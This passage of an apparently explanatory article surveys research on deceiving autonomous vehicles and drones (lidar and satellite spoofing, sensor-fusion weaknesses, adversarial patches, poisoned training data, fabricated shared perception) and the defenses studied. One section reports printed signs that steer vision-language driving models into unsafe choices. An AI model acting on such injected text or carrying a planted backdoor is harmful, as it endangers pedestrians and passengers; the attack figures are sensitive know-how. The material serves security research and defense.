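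In 2023, Cao and a different group did the reverse in *You Can't See Me*, hiding a real obstacle by replacing its echoes with false ones that appeared so close to the sensor that the software discarded them automatically. In tests with a moving vehicle, they removed 90% of the obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. But the vehicle moved at no more than 5 km/h and the laser was within 10 m of it, according to a comparison by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

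At the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Sato and colleagues presented a roadside device that can track a vehicle's lidar from 110 m away as the vehicle approaches at 60 km/h. The device floods the sensor with pulses, which hides the real echoes. In the main test, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, toward a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. A detection program searched each scan for the pedestrian.

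The researchers tried two recent lidars. One of them sends its pulses in a pattern that helps it recognize its own echoes and reject foreign ones, so they adapted the attack to get around this check. At 60 km/h they measured these results:

| Distance to pedestrian | No pulse check: detected without attack | No pulse check: hidden by attack | Pulse check: detected without attack | Pulse check: hidden by attack |
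|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, not counting reaction time. With the lidar that lacked the pulse check, the pedestrian therefore stayed hidden until it was almost too late to stop. With the other lidar, the attack made no obvious difference between 20 and 30 m, because the program missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack.

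Sato and colleagues also attacked a small test vehicle that steered itself with the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without the attack but drove into it when attacked. This test ran at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test site. In another test, run at 15 km/h, the highest speed the test road allowed, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The fast tests had a human driver, so nobody has shown the complete attack on a self-driving vehicle at road speed, though the fast tests and the self-driving tests together make it plausible.

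The device is costly and works only on flat, straight roads. Injecting the false wall also required an older lidar that scans in a predictable order. Newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which blocks such injections but not the flooding attack that hides objects.

A mirror is far cheaper than a tracking laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to make Autoware detect phantom obstacles or miss real ones. A mirror transmits nothing, but the attacker has to place it where the lidar's beams will hit it at a suitable angle.

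Many vehicles also use lidar to find their own position by comparing each scan with a detailed map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked three popular methods of doing this in real-world tests on ground vehicles. With all three, they shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The attacker only needs to spoil the part of the scan that the software relies on to match the map, without having to imitate an object.

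### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. It can also imitate them. A timing error of one microsecond in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 m. A careful attacker first matches the true signals and then slowly shifts the calculated position, because a sudden jump would be easy to notice.

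The attacker needs a transmitter within radio range, for example in a car that follows the target. According to Zhang and colleagues, such attacks are usually accurate only to within meters. This is enough to send a delivery drone to the wrong street but may not be enough to steer a car into a particular lane. Most autonomous vehicles also check satellite positions against data from other sensors.

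Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that drones and air taxis depend heavily on satellite positioning. These aircraft usually combine it with measurements from inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation. Inertial sensors can bridge a short gap in the satellite signal, but their errors add up quickly. Tall buildings block and reflect the signal, so a drone flying low over a city may have trouble determining its position even without an attack.

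### Sound and radio interference

The inertial sensors in most drones and cars contain a tiny mass on springs. When the vehicle accelerates or turns, the mass moves and a circuit measures how far. Sound at the right pitch can make the mass vibrate, and the circuit registers this as movement of the vehicle. A drone uses these readings to correct its balance hundreds of times a second, so a false reading can cause a correction that tips it over.

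In 2015, researchers at KAIST in South Korea used sound to attack two drones. One lost control and crashed in all 20 attempts, but the speaker was mounted on the drone. From farther away, an attacker has to aim the sound precisely and overcome background noise and the sensor's casing. Some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors that respond to different pitches, which makes it harder to disturb them all at once. Sound can also shake a camera's stabilizer and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the electrical signals inside a sensor.

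Car radar sends out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. An attacker who imitates the wave with a different delay can make an object appear at a false distance, and a strong enough signal can hide a real one. Tags made of specially structured material can do both without a power supply.

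Automatic emergency braking often relies on radar, but Zhang and colleagues list several obstacles to a radar attack. The false signal fades with distance and has to match the radar's own transmission, and the attacker has to keep sending it until the tracking software accepts the false object.

### Why fusion is not a majority vote

A vehicle with a camera, lidar, radar and satellite receiver might seem safe as long as most of them are right. But combining their readings, which engineers call sensor fusion, usually doesn't work by counting votes. To estimate position, most vehicles use a Kalman filter or something similar, which weights each reading by how certain it is supposed to be. If the readings are *x*ᵢ and their standard deviations are *σ*ᵢ, the combined estimate is:

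*x̂* = Σ(*x*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ²) / Σ(1 / *σ*ᵢ²)

Suppose a robotaxi is exactly in the middle of its lane, on a road with few landmarks for the lidar to match with the map. A spoofed satellite signal places the car 2 m too far to the right, and the receiver reports this position as very precise:

| Source | Reading (meters right of center) | Stated uncertainty *σ* | Weight 1/*σ*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and map | 0 | 0.5 m | 4 |
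| Camera and lane markings | 0 | 0.5 m | 4 |
| Wheels and inertial sensors | 0 | 1 m | 1 |
| Satellite receiver (spoofed) | 2 | 0.1 m | 100 |

The estimate is 200 / 109, or about 1.8 m to the right. The car is actually centered, so the software's correction steers it 1.8 m too far left, even though three of the four sensors are correct. In a lane 3.5 m wide, this puts the middle of the car over the lane line. If the lidar has clear landmarks and an uncertainty of 0.05 m, its weight rises to 400 and the error shrinks to about 0.4 m. A false signal that is dangerous on one stretch of road can therefore be nearly harmless on another with clearer landmarks.

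Real filters also reject any reading too far from the predicted position. An attacker can get past this check by starting with a small error. Once the filter accepts it, the next prediction moves slightly in the false direction, so the filter will accept a larger error. Eventually the prediction is so far off that the filter rejects the true lidar reading instead.

Shen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with an attack called FusionRipper. It uses false satellite signals to introduce a small position offset, waits until the other sensors' readings are uncertain, and then rapidly increases the offset. They tested it in simulation on Apollo's positioning software, using sensor recordings from real drives. With the best settings for each recording and up to two minutes of attack, the position error was large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming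 traffic in at least 91.3%. These figures assume that the attacker can stay close to the car and track its position continuously. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main difficulty in practice is keeping the false signal uninterrupted.

Fusing reports of objects involves a different choice. The software can brake if either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, or only if both do. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of deceiving the lidar and a 10% chance of deceiving the camera, whether the aim is to hide an object or to create one:

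| Rule for braking | Chance of hiding a real obstacle | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 9% | 91% |
| Both must agree | 91% | 9% |
| Two out of three, with a radar as hard to deceive as the camera | 17% | 17% |

A real majority vote would do fairly well here, but the sensors aren't equally good at everything. A camera may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and many car radars are poor at recognizing stationary objects. If the camera and radar could always outvote the lidar, the car might ignore the only sensor that had detected the pedestrian. Engineers therefore give more weight to whichever sensor should be most reliable in the circumstances, and an attacker can exploit this weighting.

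Fusion still makes most attacks harder, but researchers have often tested attacks without it. Zhang and colleagues found that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tried against a system with fusion. Most published success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be against a vehicle that uses it.

Later stages of the software can also enlarge a perception error. Faking a convincing object within 5 m of a modern lidar is hard, but an attacker can create a false vehicle farther away and move it toward the car's path. The prediction software may then forecast a collision, making the car brake hard. In experiments on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software discarded that car's history, and the autonomous vehicle briefly had no prediction of where the other car would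 go. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a fusion network miss a vehicle 10 m ahead.

### Vehicles that can read

Newer designs replace some or all of the separate modules. An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn camera pictures into driving actions. Other designs use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text as output. Such a model may handle unusual scenes better because its training covers much more than driving. However, it can also process text in the pictures, so an attacker can give it written instructions.

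In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with signs that people can also read. They assumed the attacker knows the model's task and can try out signs on a copy of the model. Their method searches for wording and colors that work in many views of the same kind of scene. The wording mattered most, but a sign with the right words could fail in one color and work in another.

In one task, a drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was on a crowded one. In another, a car had to wait while pedestrians crossed. In a third, a drone had to look for a missing police car, with a decoy nearby. Finally, the researchers placed printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked. The table shows how often two models made the choice the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover pictures the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

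| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when there was no sign, but it was easier to deceive with a sign, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. One of its answers about the robot car included a warning that driving forward might cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what a sign is for.

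Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such signs. The robot car's success rates come from photographs taken with its camera, so they measure wrong commands rather than collisions. The 33% for InternVL without any sign shows that its driving performance was already poor.

Patches without readable text can also affect such models. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on a simulated bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a billboard beside a highway. The crosswalk attack was designed to make the model accelerate toward a pedestrian, and the highway attack to make it turn right into a concrete barrier. Three driving models gave the dangerous advice in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with about 4% to 6% without a patch. The wrong advice typically lasted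 for six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds at half a second per frame, which is too long for software to filter out as a momentary error.

All three are research models that use only a camera. Fernandez and colleagues argue that weaknesses found in simulation carry over reliably to physical systems, but Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars give reason to doubt this. The patches show that language-based reasoning alone doesn't protect these models, but not how often a printed billboard would work on a real highway.

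End-to-end systems have similar weaknesses. *AD²* (2026) simulated the kind of camera-signal interference that sound or electromagnetic waves might cause, and found that disturbing only some of the frames made advanced driving systems perform much worse. Background noise and stray electromagnetic waves would make it difficult to produce exactly the right disturbance in a real vehicle.

### One braking decision and three protections

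Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 60 km/h toward a van that has broken down in its lane. The robotaxi takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 25 m to stop. An attacker at the roadside hides the van from the lidar until the robotaxi is 20 m away. Because the software gives the lidar more weight than the camera, the robotaxi starts braking only 15 m from the van and hits it at about 30 km/h. If the attack lasts until the robotaxi is 10 m away, the impact speed is about 52 km/h.

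Segmentation doesn't help, because the attacker never enters a zone. The false measurement comes from the car's own lidar, over the correct wire and with a valid cryptographic code. Eslami and Yu note that attackers can manipulate what a sensor receives without breaching any internal system. A gateway could detect the false message only if it had other data showing that the van is there.

An air gap would not stop the attack either, because the laser would work just as well if the operator removed the car's modem. Removing it might even leave the car worse off, because the car would miss any report of the van that an earlier robotaxi had sent over the command link.

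The fail-safe should be the last line of defense, but nothing triggers it. The lidar still sends data on time, so no watchdog timer runs out. The brakes have power and the computers' outputs match. The software detects a clear road, so it does not bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A separate emergency-braking controller with its own radar could still stop the car, unless the attacker spoofs the radar too. If that controller used the same lidar, it would also miss the van.

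An attacker could instead create a false van when the road ahead is empty. Segmentation and the air gap fail for the same reasons as before, but this time the fail-safe works as designed. The car brakes hard and stops in its lane, and it may stay there as long as the false van does. A driver following 15 m behind with a 1.5-second reaction time would hit the car at a relative speed of about 38 km/h.

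A designer can't solve both problems by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are, because more sensitive braking lowers the risk of a crash from a hidden van but raises the risk from a false one, and less sensitive braking does the opposite. The heated tank has the same weakness in principle, since someone could cool its thermometer from outside while the liquid overheated, but they would first have to get past the plant's locked gate.

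### How much it matters on real roads

There are good reasons to be skeptical about the practical threat from these attacks. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and the attacks on inertial sensors and radar require the attacker to be close to the target or have precise knowledge of it. None of the experiments described here used a working robotaxi with its full set of sensors and maps. Putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood is an easier way to stop it, and there are simpler ways to hurt people than aiming a laser that tracks moving cars. There are hardly any documented cases of someone deceiving a vehicle's camera or lidar on a public road to cause harm.

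Unlike other perception attacks, satellite jamming and spoofing are common near war zones such as Ukraine. In 2024, the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month because interference prevented safe landings by satellite navigation. Civilian drivers also use jammers, usually to stop their employers from tracking them. In 2013, the US communications regulator proposed a fine of nearly $32,000 for a truck driver whose jammer had disrupted a landing aid at Newark airport. Jamming and spoofing are therefore an existing threat to delivery drones, which depend on satellite positions, but a more speculative one to robotaxis with lidar and detailed maps.

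Researchers can reply that a low average success rate offers little reassurance, because an attacker only needs a patch that works on the chosen vehicle, and two of the 30 combinations worked every time. This matters more for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. Attackers can also overcome practical limits quickly. Within about two years, the highest speed and distance at which published attacks hid an object from a moving lidar rose from 5 km/h and 10 m to 60 km/h and 110 m.

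These attacks may also be starting to require less skill. Zhang and colleagues gave research papers to three language models from 2025 and asked them to analyze the attacks and suggest stronger ones. Experts judged 80% to 100% of the suggestions to be valid. Nobody built the suggested attacks, but the result is some evidence that expertise in driving software is becoming less of a barrier. An attacker would still have to do physical work, such as aiming a laser or placing a transmitter.

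Sato and colleagues also answer the argument that sensor fusion would stop their attack. They say that driverless cars rely heavily on lidar, that an attacker could use several devices at once, and that other researchers have found weaknesses in cameras and radar. This reply is only partly convincing, because their self-driving test vehicle detected objects with lidar alone, so its crash doesn't show what a camera or radar would have changed. Deceiving several kinds of sensor at once is also much harder than deceiving one.

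The researchers are more persuasive about motive. Making a robotaxi run into a parked car would damage public trust in the technology itself, while breaking its window with a rock would reveal no flaw in the technology. The researchers informed companies that make highly automated vehicles before publishing. Those companies could test the attack on their own cars with all the sensors running, though publishing the results would also tell attackers which cars are vulnerable.

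## How one deception can spread through a fleet

The roadside laser, the printed sign and the false satellite signal each deceive one vehicle or a few within range. The effects can spread to other vehicles in a fleet because they run the same software, exchange reports, sometimes follow one another closely and rely on the same remote staff.

### Identical software

A printed patch on a billboard that makes one robotaxi overlook a pedestrian can do the same to others with the same cameras and software. If 20 of an operator's cars pass the billboard each hour, that makes 480 passes a day, so even a patch that works only once in 100 passes would deceive a car about five times a day.

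An attacker without a copy of the fleet's software has to design the patch on another model and hope that the effect carries over. Researchers measure this with the transfer rate *T*:

*T* = *S*(target model) / *S*(source model)

*S* is the attack's success rate, the source model is the one the attacker used to design the patch, and the target model is the one in the vehicle. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured *T* for three research models that use language to reason about driving. The table shows how often a patch on a simulated bus shelter made each model recommend driving on toward a pedestrian:

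| Source model | Target: Dolphins | Target: OmniDrive | Target: LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper reports transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 for this scene, but one of them is too low. The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so its *T* should be about 1.01, not 0.85. Each figure comes from only five simulated drives, so small differences mean little, but the patches clearly kept most of their effect when transferred.

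*Off the Rails* (2026) found much less transfer with an attack that changes the front camera's picture too slightly for a person to notice. The attack cut its source model's driving score from 0.87 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a closely related model fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and models from a different family were hardly affected. The related models resize the picture in the same way and use the same type of network to extract features from it. Fernandez and colleagues trace most of the weakness to the part of the model that processes pictures. A large printed patch probably survives resizing better than an invisible change does, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers.

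Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Off the Rails* counts an attack as successful if the driving score falls at all, and by that measure even a patch of random colors succeeded in 42% to 55% of recorded drives. For traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success rates of nearly 100% on the network used to create the attack and up to 74% on other networks. *SwitchPatch* (2025) found that similarity between models mattered much more for networks that classify a picture than for those that locate objects in it.

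Published transfer rates are also a poor guide to how well attacks work on commercial cars. Wang and colleagues tried sign patches on such cars, and most failed, but one that worked every time had a transfer rate below 20% in the paper that introduced it.

If every car in a fleet runs the same model, a patch that works on one car should work on any other that encounters it under similar conditions. A routine software update may not stop the attack. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch worked about as well on a different variant of its source model, and on a version with further training, as it did when the attacker knew the exact model.

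### The price of a second model

An operator could install a different driving model in half of its 1,000 cars. Suppose every car passes a patch that deceives 80% of the cars with the first model. If the transfer rate is 0.8, the patch deceives 400 cars with the first model and 320 with the second. The total is 720, compared with 800 if every car used the first model. With no transfer, the patch deceives 400. A second model therefore adds much more protection if it processes images differently from the first, and may add little if both use the same popular image network.

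Developing and testing a second driving system would be expensive, and each system would accumulate driving experience more slowly. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day, a fault that occurs once in a million kilometers appears about every five days if all the cars use the same system. If the cars are split evenly between two systems, a fault in either one takes about ten days to appear.

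The second model may also be worse at driving. Suppose the first has one injury crash per 10 million km and the second has one per 5 million. The fleet drives 73 million km a year, so the first model alone would have about 7.3 injury crashes and the mixed fleet about 11. The operator would accept nearly four extra injury crashes a year to protect against an attack that might never happen.

Running several models in each car avoids dividing the fleet but needs more computing power. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, combining the models' answers lowered the attacks' success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points, and the patches still worked 58% to 64% of the time. On this evidence, a second driving model is not worth adding unless tests show that few attacks transfer to it.

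### Poisoned training data

A false perception can also enter the model before any car uses it. Operators collect unusual scenes from their vehicles, label them and train the next version of the model on them, which then goes to the whole fleet as a correctly signed update. In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger.

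In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a sign detector that recognized ordinary stop signs but mistook more than 90% of those with a small sticker for speed limit signs. They had control over the training that an outside attacker would lack. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, which suggests that an attacker may need to control very little of the training data. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a robotaxi's perception software.

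An outsider could stage odd scenes in front of the cars, but labelers would probably identify the objects correctly. Someone at the labeling contractor could do more damage. Operators can record where each training example came from and limit how many come from one vehicle, place or labeler. Testing the finished model is less reliable, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears.

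### True messages, false conclusions

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a nearly empty street that Google Maps showed as congested. He had pulled a handcart along the street containing 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps. The phones accurately reported their positions and very low speeds, and Google's software treated them as many cars stuck in traffic.

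Digital signatures would not have prevented this. A valid signature proves which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it can't prove that a phone is in a car. Likewise, a robotaxi that brakes for a false lidar echo can report a nonexistent obstacle to its back end and sign the false report with its genuine key.

A cart like Weckert's could make a fleet avoid a street if the fleet takes its traffic data from the public's phones. An operator that measures traffic only with its own cars is harder to mislead, because the attacker would have to slow those cars down. Eslami and Yu also warn that an attacker impersonating a legitimate vehicle could send forged congestion reports and influence traffic across a whole region. Signatures do help against forged reports of this kind.

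A shared map can make a brief deception last. If a car mistakes a printed sign for a road closure and the back end adds the closure to the map, other cars will keep avoiding the road after the attacker removes the sign. The operator can require several cars to confirm a change and can let unconfirmed changes expire. Three confirmations are strong evidence if the cars' errors are independent, but if the cars all run the same model and the sign deceives it every time, a sign that fools one car will fool all three. The confirmation should therefore come from a different kind of source, such as another type of sensor, a person who looks at the picture, or the city's list of closures.

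### Vehicles that share what they see

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles go beyond hazard reports and exchange sensor data many times a second, so a car behind a truck can detect a cyclist in front of the truck. The vehicles may share raw lidar points, a list of detected objects or, as a compromise, features, which are partly processed data from inside the neural network that detects objects. Companies have tested such systems on public roads, but a robotaxi can drive without one.

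Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, studied what one dishonest participant can do. They gave the attacker control of a vehicle with a valid identity and simulated groups of three to five connected vehicles. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, and how often the researchers' own defense detected the attack:

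| What vehicles share | False car added | Detected | Real car hidden | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Features | 90.0% | 83.4% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| List of objects | 98.7% | 80.8% | 0.3% | Not applicable |

The last row shows that the format matters. Anyone can add an object to a shared list, but leaving one out has no effect if an honest vehicle still reports it. A false car counted as a success if the detected object overlapped the intended place at all, which is a generous standard.

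They then recorded drives by three real cars in a test town in Michigan and added false data to the recordings. In one case, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching car, and Apollo registered a collision as it merged into the road.

In the defense, each vehicle sends the others a simple map of the areas it considers free, occupied or unknown. If the shared data puts a car where an honest vehicle has seen empty road, the system raises an alarm. In the merging case, the warning came 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. The paper's headline detection rate is 91.5%, with under 3% false alarms, but its results for each kind of attack, shown in the table, are lower, at 81% to 84%.

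This kind of cross-check works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the place in question, and it is weaker for small objects. The system found only about 38% of missing pedestrians, including those the perception software had missed without any attack, and it raised a false alarm in about 14% of normal cases.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a way around such checks. Instead of inventing or deleting a car, the attacker shifts a real car's position in the shared data by at most half a meter per scan. The false position still overlaps the true one, so the vehicles' maps barely disagree. But the tracking software follows the shift and predicts that the car is about to change lanes. Existing defenses caught at most about 13% of these attacks. In a driving simulation, the victim vehicle braked without reason in 9 of 12 runs. When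 the attack shifted a real obstacle out of the lane in the shared data, the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

The attack also worked between vehicles with different perception models, because the vehicles converted their features to a common format to share them. Using different models across a fleet therefore gives little protection against attacks that spread through shared features.

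Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defense that compares the shared features only around objects close enough to matter. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated data and about half in recordings from real roads, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every scan, a system that scans ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car could not brake for each one. Ignoring the suspicious vehicle's data for a while would be more reasonable.

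Misbehavior detection tests over a longer period whether a vehicle's messages are physically possible and agree with one another. A car can't jump 200 m in a second, for instance. A vehicle that keeps failing loses its key. The method works only if the lies are large or frequent enough to stand out and the other vehicles learn that the key has been revoked. Voting among the vehicles may not help because, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out, an attacker can send false data only to the victim and the truth to everyone else.

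### Vehicles that follow one another

Trucks in a platoon drive close together to save fuel. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, a truck measures the gap to the one ahead and adjusts its speed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control also uses the speed and acceleration that the truck ahead reports by radio, which allows a shorter gap. A false report therefore changes the follower's speed, which affects every truck behind it.

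Whether the disturbance grows depends on string stability. Suppose the lead truck's speed varies in a regular wave. For each frequency *ω* of that wave, engineers compare the size of one truck's speed variation with that of the truck ahead:

*G*(*ω*) = variation of truck *i* / variation of truck *i* − 1

A platoon is string stable if *G*(*ω*) is at most 1 at every frequency. A speed variation of 1 m/s shrinks to about 0.35 m/s by the tenth follower if *G* is 0.9, and grows to about 2.6 m/s if *G* is 1.1.

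*Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) simulated ten cars on a 300-meter ring road, some with human drivers and some with adaptive cruise control. One of its six attacks delayed certain cars' information about the car ahead by several seconds. When three attacked cars had other cars between them, they did not crash, probably because the cars in between damped the disturbance before it reached the next attacked car. When two of the three were adjacent, a collision followed after about 26 seconds with electric cars and 20 seconds with combustion cars.

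Li and colleagues conclude that electric cars are inherently more stable than combustion cars. Their simulation supports this less strongly than it seems, because the electric and combustion cars also had different cruise control settings. Even without an attack, average speed variation in one scenario rose from 0.57 to 1.04 m/s among the combustion cars, while it stayed at about 0.23 m/s among the electric ones. The combustion cars were already unstable, and better settings might have corrected that.

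Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, model a platoon in which each follower calculates its acceleration command *u* like this:

*u* = *k*ₚ*e* + *k*_d*ė* + *a*

Here *e* is the actual gap minus the desired gap, *ė* is its rate of change, *a* is the acceleration that the vehicle ahead reports, and *k*ₚ and *k*_d set how strongly the follower reacts to *e* and *ė*. If an attacker adds a constant false amount Δ to *a*, the follower speeds up until the shortened gap offsets Δ, at *e* = −Δ/*k*ₚ. The follower's own distance sensor therefore limits the error but may not prevent a crash. With an illustrative *k*ₚ of 0.2 per second squared, a false 1 m/s² makes the gap 5 m too short. A false 3 m/s² would make it 15 m too short, causing a crash if the desired gap is 14.5 m.

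Vyas and Dey's attacker also falsifies a battery sensor's reading, which changes how much power the motor receives. As a defense, they trained a controller that corrects the follower's command, and it prevented collisions in their simulations. The controller needs accurate sensors on the follower and a model of how the vehicle ahead will behave. If that vehicle brakes for a deer, its true report might look like an attack. A simpler defense is to ignore the radio and leave a longer gap, which gives up some of the fuel savings.

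If each drone in a formation keeps a fixed distance from the leader's reported position, a false satellite signal that shifts that position by 10 m also shifts every follower by 10 m. If the same signal also deceives the followers, the whole formation can drift while every drone measures the correct spacing.

### Discarding the extremes

Vehicles without a leader can agree on a common speed by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbors'. One vehicle that reports false values can pull the whole group toward any speed. Resilient consensus limits this influence. The method assumes that at most *F* of each vehicle's neighbors report false values. Each vehicle discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own.

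Suppose a drone flying at 20.0 m/s has seven neighbors, and two of them report false speeds, so *F* is 2. The other five report 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 m/s, and the two false reports are both 35 m/s. An ordinary average, including the drone's own speed, would be 23.75 m/s. Under the resilient rule, the drone discards both 35s along with 19.8 and 19.9, then averages 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and its own 20.0 to get about 20.1 m/s.

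A less extreme false report would escape being discarded only if it fell within the honest range of 19.8 to 20.2 m/s, because any value higher than every honest one is among the two highest. If a third liar replaced the neighbor at 20.2, one false report of 35 would remain and the result would be about 23.8 m/s.

Having seven neighbors protects a single drone's calculation, but it does not guarantee that the whole network will agree. For example, one group of drones may be flying at 20 m/s and another at 25, with each drone having five neighbors in its own group and two in the other. Every drone discards the two outside values as extremes, so the groups never agree, even though every drone reports its speed truthfully.

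Heath LeBlanc and colleagues proved in 2013 that the network agrees on a value within the honest range if it is "(2*F* + 1)-robust" and no honest vehicle has more than *F* lying neighbors. When *F* is 2, this kind of robustness requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of vehicles, at least one vehicle in one of the groups has five or more neighbors outside its own group. If the entire network has at most two liars, a weaker condition is enough, and eight vehicles that all receive one another's messages meet it. A line of trucks that each receive messages only from the one or two ahead cannot meet either condition.

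The rule also assumes that an extreme value is probably false. When a truck brakes hard, however, it reports a true but extreme speed that its neighbors must not discard. Resilient consensus therefore suits slowly changing quantities, such as a formation's target speed, better than emergency warnings. It also fails if one false satellite signal deceives six of the seven neighbors, because *F* has to count every neighbor with a false value, whether dishonest or deceived.

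*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes a related method called ROBOSAC, which chooses which neighbors to trust. A vehicle combines its perception with that of a random group of neighbors and checks whether the result still fits what it sees alone. If two of seven neighbors send false data, a random group of three excludes both in 10 of 35 cases, so the vehicle usually finds a reliable group within a few tries. But the check works only if false data changes the result noticeably. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests, ROBOSAC caught no more than 5% of the attacks that moved a car slightly.

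### Staff who see through the same sensors

Remote staff could recognize a deception that the cars miss, but they depend on the cars to show them the scene and often to tell them which car needs attention. One example is *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a design from Purdue University and Toyota's research laboratory that is meant to spare operators from watching video from hundreds of cars. Each car instead sends a short message with the nearby parts of its map, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. A language model at the back end describes the situation and gives it an urgency score, which determines which cars operators look at first. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

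The message is about 40 kB, compared with 25 MB for the camera pictures. Over a public 5G network, it arrived in 80 to 200 ms instead of 800 to 1,000 ms. The smaller message is useful, but it leaves out the evidence that could expose a false perception. If a laser hides a broken-down van from the lidar and the software misses it, the van is also missing from the message. The planned path then appears clear and should score close to 0. A second car that has stopped for a van that isn't there should score around 5, because its plan is safe but inefficient. The operator would therefore attend to the second car first, even though the first car is the one in danger.

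This is an inference from the design rather than an experimental result, but the training data Peng and colleagues built makes it more likely. They paired both good and bad driving plans with accurate scene descriptions, which teaches the model to recognize bad plans but not to notice when a reasonable plan is based on a false description.

Operators can reduce the risk by requesting camera pictures from a random sample of cars, and also whenever one car reports an object that a nearby car doesn't. Requesting pictures once a minute from 1% of a 1,000-car fleet would use about 250 MB, compared with 25 GB for the whole fleet. A person who sees the picture may notice the van if the attack affected only the lidar.

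An attacker who creates many false obstacles can also overwhelm the staff, as the San Francisco blackout did by accident. Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue but might not keep the answers accurate, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures of overlapping objects for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An assistant who has just dismissed 99 false obstacles may dismiss a real one, although nobody has established the size of this effect for remote assistance.

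The back end can group requests from the same place, so that one assistant answers for 20 cars stopped at the same object. This reduces the assistants' workload during an attack or a blackout, but a wrong answer sends 20 cars past the object instead of one. A sensible compromise is to apply the answer to one car first, watch it pass, and have a second assistant check the picture before the others follow.

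## Detecting false perception and limiting the harm it can do

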